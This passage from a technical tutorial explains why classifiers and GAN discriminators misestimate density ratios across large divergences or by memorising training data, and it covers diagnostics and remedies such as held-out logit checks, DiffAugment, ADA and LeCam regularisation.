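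Suppose the regression has found the right direction and only the scale is unknown. Real samples have an average logit of 125 at the true scale, 62.5 at half that scale, and 250 at twice that scale. The expected loss is below $10^{-13}$ in all three cases, so no realistic dataset can distinguish them. Yet the estimated ratio at a typical real sample is about $10^{27}$ at half the true scale and more than $10^{108}$ at twice.

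If we know that both distributions are normal with unit variance, we can still estimate the KL divergence from the samples, as half the squared distance between the two sample means. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, this estimate is typically within 0.3 nats of the true value of 125. This is an exception to the advice against estimating two densities separately, because fitting each one can work where a classifier fails if we know the family they belong to.

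### The density chasm

A classifier can reach almost perfect accuracy while estimating the density ratio poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They suspected that a limited sample was enough to cause it, and tested this on an example that ruled out the other explanations.

Rhodes and colleagues estimated the density ratio between two one-dimensional normal distributions with standard deviations $10^{-6}$ and 1. The log ratio is a parabola, $b-wx^2$. They fixed $b$ at its true value and found $w$ by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor a poor optimiser could cause an error. With 10,000 samples, the value of $w$ that minimised the loss was still far from the true value.

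The reason is the gap between the two sets of samples. Those from the narrow distribution lie within a few millionths of zero, while the closest of 10,000 samples from the wide distribution is typically about 0.0001 away, a hundred times the narrow distribution's standard deviation. Any parabola that crosses zero in this gap separates the two sets, and such parabolas have values of $w$ that differ by a factor of several hundred.

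More data reduces the error very slowly. Over the range that Rhodes and colleagues tested, each tenfold increase in sample size lowered the error by about the same amount. They found the same inefficiency with other common classification losses.

They report that classifiers typically estimate ratios well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats, but often very badly above that. One of their tests compared pairs of correlated normal variables with independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, each pair adds 0.51 nats, so the divergence reaches 20 nats at about 40 pairs, or 80 dimensions. Single classifiers became severely inaccurate beyond that point.

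The problem also appears with real data, such as MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Rhodes and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the digits from samples of a normal distribution fitted to them, then multiplied the normal density by the estimated ratio to get a model of the digits. The normal distribution alone scored 2.01 bits per pixel, where lower is better. The classifier's correction brought this to between 1.96 and 2.01, depending on how they measured it. Telescoping estimation, which splits the gap between the two distributions into smaller ones, reached about 1.35, an improvement of roughly 360 nats per image over the normal distribution alone. The single classifier missed most of that improvement.

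The 20-nat threshold is a rule of thumb, since estimation in the one-dimensional problem fails at only 13.3 nats with 10,000 samples. The actual threshold depends on the sample size and on the assumptions about the ratio built into the model.

### Does the error grow exponentially with the gap?

Kitazawa offers a theoretical reason for the failure, in the form of a lower bound on the error. Let $r$ be the true ratio and $\hat r$ the estimate, and define the error of order $p$ as

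$$\mathrm{err}_p=\big(\mathbb{E}\,|\hat r-r|^p\big)^{1/p},$$

with the average taken over the distribution in the denominator. Order 1 is the mean absolute error and order 2 is the root-mean-square error. With $L$ and $K$ as the Lipschitz constants of the log ratio and of the estimator, the bound for large $n$ is

$$n^{1/d}\;\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_p]\;\ge\;\frac1L\,e^{\frac{p-1}{p}\mathrm{KL}-1}\;-\;K\cdot\text{diameter of the region}.$$

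The KL divergence here is measured from the numerator distribution to the denominator distribution. Increasing it from 1 to 14 nats multiplies the exponential term for the root-mean-square error by 665. The expression for the mean absolute error does not contain the KL divergence.

The exponential comes from a short calculation about the true ratio, in which the second step uses the fact that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average:

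$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{denominator}}[r^p]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{numerator}}\big[e^{(p-1)\log r}\big]\;\ge\;e^{(p-1)\mathrm{KL}}$$

To turn this into a statement about the estimator, Kitazawa has to show that the ratio at $x$ differs from the ratio at the nearest sample. The proof therefore assumes that the log ratio $T$ is bi-Lipschitz, which means that for any two points,

$$\tfrac1L\|x-y\|\;\le\;|T(x)-T(y)|\;\le\;L\|x-y\|.$$

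No real-valued function satisfies the left-hand inequality on an open region of two or more dimensions. On any circle inside the region, the difference in $T$ between the two ends of a diameter changes sign when the diameter rotates by half a turn, because the ends swap places. Since $T$ is continuous, the difference must be zero at some angle. The two ends then have the same log ratio, which violates the inequality. The shifted normal distributions also violate it, because their log ratio is constant in every direction that leaves the sum of the coordinates unchanged. The argument does not apply to a curve, but a curve has no volume, so distributions confined to one lack the densities that the theorem also requires.

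The weaker assumption that the slope of the log ratio is never too small might be enough to repair this step, because the nearest sample rarely lies exactly in a direction where the ratio stays constant.

But the subtracted term would still make the bound negative unless the two distributions are close. Kitazawa's estimator matches the true ratio at the samples, up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. Once the samples fill the region, the true ratio must therefore have Lipschitz constant $K$ too. Its average over the denominator distribution is 1, so it is at most 1 somewhere and can never exceed $1+K\cdot\text{diameter}$. Since $L$ is greater than 1, the right-hand side of the bound is then positive only if $K\cdot\text{diameter}$ is below 0.58, which means the ratio never exceeds 1.58 and the KL divergence is less than half a nat. For any larger gap, the lower bound on the error is negative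 and therefore uninformative.

The higher moments of the true ratio still grow at least exponentially with the KL divergence, but this does not mean that estimators get worse at the same rate.

Kitazawa's experiments have a similar limitation. They used the same kinds of normal distribution as the tests on dimension, but kept the data five-dimensional and varied the KL divergence from 1 to 14 nats, with training sets of 10,000 samples. As the divergence increased, the mean absolute error rose only mildly, the root-mean-square error rose steeply, and the error of order 3 rose faster still. Both loss functions tested gave this pattern.

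An estimator that has learned nothing and always outputs 1 would produce much the same pattern. Its mean absolute error is at most 2, however large the gap. Its root-mean-square error for two shifted normal distributions is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, or 1.2 million at 14 nats, because the true ratio is sometimes enormous. Kitazawa recommends the root-mean-square error for comparing estimators because the mean absolute error barely changes with the gap. On synthetic data, where the true ratio is known, the error of the log ratio is more informative because a few huge ratios do not dominate it.

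### How large a divergence can a sample prove?

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives firmer grounds for an exponential data requirement. It proves that if a method uses $N$ samples from $q$ to compute a high-confidence lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, and the guarantee holds for all distributions, then the bound can hardly ever exceed $\log N$, even when $p$ is known exactly.

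The proof replaces $q$ with a slightly different distribution:

$$\tilde q=\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)q+\tfrac1N\,p$$

1. The density of $\tilde q$ is at least $p/N$ everywhere. The ratio $p/\tilde q$ therefore never exceeds $N$, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|\tilde q)$ is at most $\log N$.
2. Each sample from $\tilde q$ has only a $1/N$ chance of coming from the added part. With probability of at least a quarter, none of the $N$ samples does.
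3. In that case the samples look exactly like samples from $q$. A method that is safe for $\tilde q$ must therefore usually return $\log N$ or less for $q$ as well.

With 10,000 samples the limit is 9.2 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Proving that the shifted normal distributions are 12.5 nats apart at $d=100$ would take about 270,000 samples, and proving that they are 125 nats apart at $d=1{,}000$ would take about $10^{54}$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for the case where both distributions are known only through samples.

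Mutual information is also a KL divergence, so estimates of it have a similar limit. McAllester and Stratos show that a lower bound computed from $N$ pairs and valid with 99 per cent confidence will rarely exceed $2\log N+5$, which is about 23 nats for 10,000 pairs.

They also compared estimators on two correlated normal vectors with 128 coordinates each. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs and tuned its settings to bring the result as close as possible to the true value. The table gives some of the results in nats.

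| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator trained with the Jensen–Shannon loss | 1.50 | 5.55 | 13.41 |
| Contrastive predictive coding (picks the true partner out of a batch) | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Donsker–Varadhan (another lower bound on KL) | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| Difference of entropies, with normal densities | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

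The contrastive estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, here 4.85. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate is higher, but McAllester and Stratos warn that it is very unstable and that this figure is not typical. Only the difference-of-entropies method is accurate. It fits one density model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$, then subtracts the second model's average log loss from the first's. It worked almost as well with logistic distributions, which have the wrong shape.

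That method is consistent with the theorem, because it offers no guarantee and assumes a family of densities. The theorem rules out a good estimate of a large divergence only when the estimate relies on the samples alone. A practical check is to compare the discriminator's average logit on held-out real data with the logarithm of the number of generated samples. If the average logit is much larger, its size depends mostly on the network's architecture and on when training stopped.

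### Surfaces that barely meet

Correlated coordinates can create a large gap in far fewer dimensions than independent ones. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.99 in both real and generated images, but the generator makes one pixel 0.5 too bright and the other 0.5 too dark. The KL divergence is 25 nats, twice that of a hundred independent coordinates with the same shift. It is so large because the difference between the pixels hardly varies, so the generator's error in that difference is about seven standard deviations. As the correlation approaches 1, the data collapse onto a line and the divergence grows without bound.

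*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) studies this extreme case. If a generator turns 100 random numbers into 3,072 pixel values, its outputs lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions, which have no volume in the 3,072-dimensional space. The paper also cites evidence that real images concentrate near a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces will almost never coincide over a whole stretch. They may cross, as two curves in a plane cross at isolated points, but a sample has zero probability of landing on the crossing.

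They proved that under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists, which scores real samples at exactly 1 and generated samples at 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then $\log 2$ and both KL divergences are infinite, even if the surfaces are so close that the generated images look excellent.

The perfect discriminator is useless to the generator because its slope is zero at almost every sample. A score cannot fall below 0, so a point that scores exactly 0 is a minimum, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. A trained discriminator only comes close to this. If its scores and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect ones, the gradient of the original generator loss, $\log(1-D)$, is smaller than

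$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. Under this loss, a better discriminator therefore means a weaker signal.

Arjovsky and Bottou checked this with DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs. The gradient of the original loss shrank quickly, in one case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps.

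With the alternative loss, $-\log D$, the gradient instead grew and became noisier, except when the DCGAN had already converged. Updates with these gradients made the samples noticeably worse. The gradient may have grown for the reason seen in the logistic regression on separated data. Once the discriminator separates the samples, scaling up its logits keeps lowering its loss, so the slopes of the logits can keep growing.

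Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the gradient of $-\log D$ has infinite variance if the errors in the discriminator's score and slope are independent random noise. They acknowledge that independence is too strong an assumption. In a real network, the slope of $D$ depends on the score, because it equals $D(1-D)$ times the slope of the logit. The gradient of $-\log D$ divides this slope by $D$, so its magnitude never exceeds that of the logit's slope. The growth they measured is therefore better evidence of instability than the theorem.

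### Why generators can still learn

These results are less damaging to GANs than they may seem, because training a generator depends more on the direction of the gradient than on an accurate ratio. For the shifted normal distributions at $d=1{,}000$, the slope of the best logit is −0.5 in every coordinate, just as it is at $d=1$, and it points towards the real data. The original loss multiplies this slope by $D$, which is below $10^{-54}$ at a typical generated sample, while the loss $-\log D$ multiplies it by $1-D$, which is almost 1. If the scale of the logit is wrong by a factor of two, the generator's step is half or twice as long but has the same direction, whereas the same error would make the ratio useless for reweighting data.

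Shannon and colleagues explain the difference by the divergence that each loss reduces. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, so it is almost flat when the distributions are far apart. The loss $-\log D$ reduces $\mathrm{KL}(M\|P)$, the divergence of the equal mixture from the real data, which has no upper limit. In the example at $d=1{,}000$, $\mathrm{KL}(M\|P)$ is about 62 nats and keeps falling as the generator approaches the data. Arjovsky and Bottou wrote the same quantity as a KL divergence minus two Jensen–Shannon divergences, and thought the minus sign pushed the distributions apart. Shannon and colleagues show that it does not, because the whole expression is itself a divergence.

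This explanation requires the real data to have some density wherever the generator puts samples. If the real and generated data lie on surfaces that do not meet, $\mathrm{KL}(M\|P)$ is infinite as well, and any useful slope has to come from the discriminator's imperfections. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) tested whether that is enough. The real data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, and the generator started with a different line, in one case parallel to the first. Although the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient here, a GAN trained on $-\log D$ moved its line onto the data. This worked only because the discriminator, a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, still had some slope at the generated samples, where a perfect discriminator would be flat.

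Larger GANs can also produce good images while their discriminators separate most real samples from generated ones. StyleGAN generates realistic faces, but when Shannon and colleagues plotted its discriminator's outputs, they found that the discriminator could easily tell real from generated images most of the time.

In Fedus and colleagues' experiments, the GAN's fit to the data could get worse as the number of dimensions rose at a fixed learning rate. Training with 100 discriminator updates per generator update also gave worse results than training with 1, 5 or 10. This is consistent with Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. With a gradient penalty, the extra updates did less harm. Another remedy is to add noise to both the real and the generated samples, which makes their distributions overlap.

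## Recognising and correcting a discriminator that memorises

So far, the discriminator has separated real from generated samples because their distributions were far apart. A flexible network can also separate them when the distributions are identical, by memorising individual training samples. Its scores are then of little use for new samples, including those the generator produces next.

### Perfect scores from identical distributions

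*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) starts from the fact that two finite sets of samples from continuous distributions have no point in common, with probability 1, even if the distributions are the same. A flexible enough discriminator can therefore score every real training sample at 1 and every generated one at 0, which raises the GAN objective to its maximum of 0. If the distributions are identical, the correct score is one half everywhere, which gives an objective of only −1.386. Training therefore pushes the discriminator away from the correct score, and a larger dataset does not change this as long as the network can still fit it.

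Thanh-Tung and colleagues prove that a discriminator with one hidden layer can keep its output above one half on all the real samples and below one half on all the generated ones, by a fixed margin. The number of parameters it needs is proportional to the dimension of the data times the number of samples. For 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images and as many generated ones, that product is about 300 million. They note that practical discriminators are of comparable size, and that a deep network may need far fewer parameters to do the same.

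Both proofs use a fixed set of generated samples. In practice the generator supplies new ones at every step, so the discriminator cannot memorise them. It can still memorise the real samples, more easily in high dimensions. Suppose that 50,000 real samples are uniform in the ten-dimensional unit cube, that the generator is perfect, and that the discriminator assigns one score to the small cube of side 0.2 around each real training sample. In one pass through the real data it also sees 50,000 generated samples, of which on average only 0.005 land in any one small cube. The score that best fits the training data there is 1/1.005, or 0.995, although the correct score is 0.5. Outside the small cubes there are no real training samples, so the best-fitting score is 0. The small cubes cover only about half a per cent of the space, so nearly every new real sample scores 0. In one dimension, an interval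 of the same width holds about 10,000 samples of each kind, and the score is close to 0.5.

### Ratio losses with no minimum

Some density-ratio losses fail more dramatically. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) works through the Pearson $\chi^2$ loss. If $u$ is the estimate of $p/q$, this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[u(x)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[u(x)].$$

With the true distributions, the loss is lowest at the true ratio. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the ratio is 1 and the loss is −1. Suppose instead that the averages are taken over 10,000 samples from each distribution, and the network outputs a million at a single sample from $P$. The second term falls by about 200, while the first term does not change because no sample from $Q$ lies at that point. A larger output lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum. The KL loss has the same defect, because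 it keeps falling as the estimated log ratio at the samples from $P$ rises without limit.

*Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this failure "train-loss hacking" and notes that it can happen even when the loss has a lower limit. An example is the logistic regression on separated samples, whose coefficients could grow indefinitely. Part of the loss cannot be negative for the true distributions, so the proposed correction prevents the sample estimate of that part from going below zero. In the experiments, estimators failed to learn the ratio without the correction and performed stably with it.

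### Checking the scores of held-out data

The first check is to set aside some real samples before training and compare the discriminator's average logit on three groups: the real training samples, the held-out real samples and newly generated ones. All three need the same preprocessing, because a difference in cropping or compression could be enough to separate them. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, reduce the comparison to one number:

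$$r_v=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{held-out}}]}{\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{generated}}]}$$

It is 0 when held-out samples score like training samples, and 1 when they score like generated ones. The table gives some invented examples.

| Training logit | Held-out logit | Generated logit | $r_v$ | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5 | −6 | 0.04 | The distributions really are far apart |
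| 6 | 0 | −6 | 0.5 | Partial memorisation |
| 6 | −5 | −6 | 0.92 | Almost complete memorisation |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Scores overlap, so $r_v$ is too noisy to interpret |

Training accuracy is close to 100 per cent in the first three cases, so only held-out samples can distinguish memorisation from the density chasm, and the two problems need different remedies. A low $r_v$ does not prove that the ratio is accurate, because the chasm leaves the scale of the logits undetermined on both training and held-out samples.

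Karras and colleagues tracked these scores while training StyleGAN2, a face generator, on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portrait photographs. The logits of real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, and held-out images scored increasingly like generated ones. The team measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images in the features of a pretrained network and is lower for better images. FID began to rise at about the time the overlap disappeared, and it rose earlier with smaller training sets.

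*Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same thing in BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of a requested class. With 10 or 20 per cent of CIFAR-10, the discriminator's training accuracy soon approached 100 per cent while its validation accuracy fell below 30 per cent. With all 50,000 training images, the gap also kept growing, but more slowly.

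### What BigGAN's scores show

The best-known figures come from the original BigGAN experiments, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) reported in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They trained on more than a million photographs from ImageNet. Their discriminators classified more than 98 per cent of the training images correctly but only 50 to 55 per cent of the validation images, whichever regularisation they used. They concluded that the discriminator memorises the training set and does no better than guessing on new images. They did not regard this as a fault, because the discriminator's purpose is to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise.

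In the online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, the first poster asks why the validation figure is not close to zero. A discriminator that accepted only memorised images would reject every validation image, as in the ten-dimensional example. One reply is that guessing gives 50 per cent. The poster comes to suspect that the network behaves arbitrarily on anything outside its training data.

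The comparison with guessing is misleading because the validation images are all real, so a discriminator that always answered "real" would score 100 per cent. A better comparison is the share of generated images that the discriminator accepts as real. Brock and colleagues report that the discriminator's loss approaches zero during training, which can happen only if it rejects nearly all generated images. If that was so when they ran the test, the discriminator was far more likely to accept an unseen photograph than a generated image. In that case it had memorised a great deal but had also learned something that carries over to new images. The figure of under 30 per cent on a fraction of CIFAR-10 indicates more severe memorisation.

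BigGAN was also more stable on a larger dataset. On ImageNet, training usually collapsed at some point, with image quality dropping from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps. On 292 million images from JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset, training stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps. Widening the network lowered FID from 18.84 to 13.75 on JFT-300M but brought no benefit on ImageNet. Brock and colleagues suggest that larger datasets may partly solve the stability problem.

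Less memorisation would explain this. At 2,048 images per step, 200,000 steps is about 320 passes through ImageNet, whereas 500,000 steps is only three or four passes through JFT-300M. The paper gives no held-out accuracy for JFT-300M, as participants in the online discussion noticed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Brock and colleagues propose a mechanism by which memorisation might cause instability, but their experiments did not confirm it. Once the discriminator is confident about every real training image, those images contribute almost no gradient, and the generated images gradually push all its outputs down. Eventually it misclassifies many real images at once and receives a sudden large correction. Changing the loss so that more images would keep contributing eliminated neither the spikes in the discriminator's weights nor the collapses. A smaller discriminator and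 dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the results worse.

### Checking the gradients

The second check is the length of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. Thanh-Tung and colleagues explain why memorisation makes it grow. If the discriminator scores a real training sample at 0.9 and a generated sample 0.1 away at 0.1, the score must have a slope of at least 8 somewhere between them. If the generator improves and the distance shrinks to 0.01, the slope must be at least 80. A correct discriminator's slope would instead approach zero as the distributions become more alike, because its scores approach one half.

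These steep slopes can reduce the variety of the generator's output. Each update averages the gradients over a batch, so one generated sample in a steep region can outweigh all the others. The update then moves many samples towards the same real image.

The gradient of the logit is the best one to measure, because the sigmoid flattens the score near 0 and 1 and can hide steep slopes at the training samples. It helps to include points halfway between real and generated samples, since the logit may be steepest there. If the gradients grow and $r_v$ grows with them, memorisation is the likely cause. If the gradients grow but held-out samples still score like training samples, the distributions are probably too far apart, and the logits are growing because nothing fixes their scale.

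The pattern of the gradient can also reveal a problem that its length does not. Karras and colleagues found that without augmentation the gradients became very simple during training because the discriminator responded to only a handful of features. This left the generator free to get everything else wrong. *MS$^3$D* (2024) reports a related change, in which the discriminator's internal representations of different real images became more and more alike during training.

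### Searching for near-copies

A memorising discriminator does not always produce a memorising generator, because the generator learns about the real images only through the discriminator's gradient. Brock and colleagues compared BigGAN's samples with their nearest training images, measured both in pixels and in the features of two pretrained classifiers, and found that they were visibly different. *Manifold Learning Benefits GANs* (Ni, Koniusz and colleagues) cites earlier work arguing that memorisation mainly affects the discriminator and is undetectable in most generators.

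Looking at a few pairs of images can detect copies but not a slight general pull towards the training set. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, use a more sensitive test:

1. Convert the training images, a set of held-out real images and a set of generated images into features with a pretrained classifier.
2. For each held-out and each generated image, find the distance to the nearest training image.
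3. Use a rank test to check whether the generated images' distances tend to be smaller.

If the generator has learned the distribution, its samples should be about as far from the training images as new real images are. Bai and colleagues found that BigGAN's CIFAR-10 samples were closer. They took their new real images from CIFAR10.1, a separately collected set of similar photographs, so some of the difference could come from how its makers chose the images.

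Among 5,000 generated images, those closer to the training set generally looked better, but quality did not visibly differ within the closest fifth, so getting even closer brings no benefit. When Bai and colleagues update the generator, they discard generated samples within a chosen distance of a training image and replace them with new ones. This reduced memorisation, often without loss of quality, but roughly doubled the training time.

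FID cannot replace this check. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of an imaginary generator that only replays its training images, and their real generator, trained on 1,000 faces, had the same FID. A search for near-copies does not measure variety, since a generator could produce one original face over and over. The birthday test detects this repetition by looking for duplicates among the generated samples.

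### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to save the networks at regular intervals and keep a version from before memorisation set in. For a density-ratio estimator, this means stopping when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (Yang and E, 2021) shows that, in a simplified GAN, stopping early can also avoid the exponential dependence on dimension.

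They replace the generator with a density $p_t$ that training can change freely at every point of the unit cube. The discriminator is a weighted sum of random ReLU features, and training adjusts only the weights. With a Wasserstein loss, a penalty on the size of the weights and a discriminator that is always at its optimum, the density changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_t(x)}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x,x_i)-\int k(x,x')\,p_t(x')\,dx',$$

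where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two points are in terms of the random features. The density rises at $x$ if the real samples are more similar to $x$ than the model's own samples are.

Yang and E bound the distance between the model and the true distribution $p_*$, using a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. At training time $t$ it is at most

$$\sqrt d\left(\frac{\|p_*-p_0\|}{\sqrt t}+\frac{C\,t}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

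where $p_0$ is the starting density and $C$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log d}$. The first term is the part of the distribution that the model has not yet learned. The second is the effect of chance features of the sample, which builds up slowly. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at $t=n^{1/3}$, which gives an error of order $n^{-1/6}$. Halving the error then takes 64 times the data in any dimension. Without further assumptions, the best possible rate for this distance is $n^{-1/d}$, and halving the error takes 1,024 times the data at $d=10$ and about $10^{30}$ times at $d=100$.

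The result also assumes that $\|p_*-p_0\|$ is finite, where the norm is the smallest size of weights with which the random features can reproduce the difference between the two densities. Yang and E consider this assumption weak, because differences with finite norm can approximate any other difference arbitrarily closely. But the approximation may require a very large norm, and the norm multiplies the error. If the features point evenly in all directions, a finite norm requires smoothness of roughly $\beta=d/2$ or more. The minimax multiplier was only 16 in any dimension under this same condition, so early stopping has not removed the curse for distributions in general. For a target outside this class, the exponent falls below 1/6 by an amount that depends on how well the class approximates the target.

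If training continues, the model converges to the training samples, however many there are. In this case the generator memorises rather than the discriminator, because the smooth kernel prevents the discriminator from singling out individual samples. Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, finds that other kinds of generative model also approach the true distribution first and then turn towards the training data.

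No formula gives the best time to stop real training, and there may be no single best time. Bai and colleagues point out that GANs learn some CIFAR-10 classes, such as cars and ships, sooner than others, such as deer and frogs. By the time the generated deer are good enough, the generator may already be memorising cars. They also note that near-copies of training images can appear before FID starts to rise, so FID alone is not enough to decide when to stop.

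### Augmenting both real and generated images

Image classifiers avoid memorisation through augmentation, or training on randomly shifted, recoloured or partly masked copies of each image. In a GAN, it matters where we apply augmentation. Zhao and colleagues compared different places to apply it in BigGAN on the full CIFAR-10, using a combination of colour changes, small shifts and a masked square.

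| Where the images are augmented | FID |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, discriminator's step only | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, both networks' steps | 8.59 |

If we augment only the real images, the generator learns to reproduce the effects of augmentation, such as masked squares and odd colours. If we augment both real and generated images but only in the discriminator's step, the discriminator never sees a clean image. In an experiment with this setup, it classified over 90 per cent of augmented images correctly but recognised fewer than 10 per cent of clean generated images as generated, so the generator could fool it without improving. The method that works, DiffAugment, also augments the generated images in the generator's step. The augmentation has to be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through it to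 the generator.

With augmentation, the discriminator estimates the ratio between the two augmented distributions. This is acceptable for a GAN, because the augmented distributions usually match only when the original ones do. But it biases estimates of the ratio at the original data points, unless the augmentation leaves the true ratio unchanged.

How much augmentation is best depends on the amount of data. Karras and colleagues found that strong augmentation worked best with 2,000 FFHQ images, while with 140,000 (the full set plus mirror images) every kind they tried did harm. Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), adjusts the strength during training. It applies a series of transformations, each with the same probability $p$, and measures overfitting by

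$$r_t=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(f_{\text{train}})],$$

the share of real training images with a positive logit minus the share with a negative one. The target is 0.6, which means that 80 per cent of the logits are positive. Training starts at $p=0$. After every four batches, or 256 images, $p$ goes up by a small fixed step if $r_t$ is above the target and down if it is below. The step is small enough that $p$ needs about 500,000 images to rise from 0 to 1. This gave better results than the best constant $p$, which tended to be too strong early in training and too weak later.

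Unlike $r_v$, $r_t$ needs no held-out data, but it cannot distinguish memorisation from a real gap between the distributions, because training images get positive logits in both cases. If $p$ keeps rising, a small held-out set is still useful for finding out why.

### How much data augmentation saves

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on subsets of FFHQ. The table shows FID.

| Training images | StyleGAN2 | With DiffAugment | With ADA |
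|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 5.46 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 7.86 | 8.13 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.45 | 10.96 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 25.66 | 21.29 |

With DiffAugment, 1,000 images gave about the same FID as 5,000 without it. By interpolation between the rows, 5,000 images with DiffAugment matched about 15,000 without it, and 10,000 matched about 22,000. The saving therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, from about fivefold to about twofold. Karras and colleagues describe the saving from ADA as often tenfold, which is more than these results show, but they stress that augmentation is no substitute for real data. Even a tenfold saving is a constant factor, tiny compared with the multipliers in the minimax calculation.

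ADA made the biggest difference on very small collections. It lowered FID from 57.26 to 18.22 on MetFaces, which has 1,336 faces from works of art, and from 97.72 to 15.71 on 1,944 crops from breast-cancer microscope images. FID is biased when there are few real images, so Karras and colleagues also report the kernel inception distance (KID), which is unbiased. KID on MetFaces, multiplied by 1,000, fell from 35.66 to 2.41. Starting from a network pretrained on FFHQ gave a KID of 3.16 without ADA and 0.81 with it, so pretraining alone helped almost as much as ADA alone.

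Shrinking the discriminator has had mixed results. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues improved BigGAN's FID from 39.78 to 29.02 by cutting both networks to a quarter of their width. Adding DiffAugment at that width improved it further, to 21.57. Karras and colleagues found that shrinking StyleGAN2's discriminator generally made the results worse and did not prevent overfitting.

These experiments also suggest that memorisation matters even in a large dataset. DiffAugment improved BigGAN's FID from 7.62 to 6.80 on all of ImageNet, and from 25.37 to 13.28 on a quarter of the images. BigGAN could produce good images with a discriminator that had memorised much of its training set, but it did better when augmentation made memorising harder.

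FID values from different papers are often not comparable. Zhao and colleagues report 8.70 for BigGAN with DiffAugment on CIFAR-10 when they compare 10,000 generated images with the validation set. Comparing 50,000 generated images with the training set gives 4.61 for the same method.

### When augmentations leak

An augmentation leaks when the generator starts to produce it, for example by drawing faces on their side. Karras and colleagues show that this need not happen as long as we could work out the original distribution from the augmented one, even if we could not recover individual images. Blacking out 90 per cent of the images is therefore safe, because the remaining 10 per cent still show what the originals look like.

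Rotation shows how an augmentation can become unsafe. Suppose that with probability $p$ we rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. If all the originals are upright, a share $1-\tfrac34p$ of the results is upright and each other orientation has a share of $\tfrac14p$. At $p=0.8$ these shares are 40 and 20 per cent, so the discriminator can detect that the originals were upright. At $p=1$ all four shares are 25 per cent, and a generator that draws every face upside down would match the data perfectly after augmentation. At $p=0.95$ the shares are 29 and 24 per cent. In theory this difference is enough to identify the original orientation, but a discriminator with few samples may not detect it.

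In experiments, rotation began to leak at a $p$ of about 0.85, and Karras and colleagues recommend staying below 0.8. ADA does not enforce this limit. With 2,000 FFHQ images, it raised $p$ almost to 1 by the end of training, and FID had already started to get worse when $p$ was about 0.5. *MS$^3$D* shows rotated faces from a generator trained with ADA on MetFaces. If $p$ approaches 0.8 on a small dataset, the safest response is to cap it or drop the transformations that are most objectionable in the output, and then inspect the samples.

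An augmentation can also leak into the generated images if we train the discriminator to ignore it. Consistency regularisation does this by penalising the discriminator for scoring an image and its augmented copy differently. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains that the leak occurs because the generator is then not penalised for producing the augmentation. When Karras and colleagues used small shifts in this way, the generated faces were shifted as well. This method is suitable only for changes that would be welcome in the output, such as mirror images of faces.

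### Limiting the scores with LeCam regularisation

Tseng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data*, restrict the discriminator's outputs and leave the images alone. They keep a running average of its output on real images, $\alpha_R$, and another on generated images, $\alpha_F$. To the discriminator's loss they add $\lambda$ times

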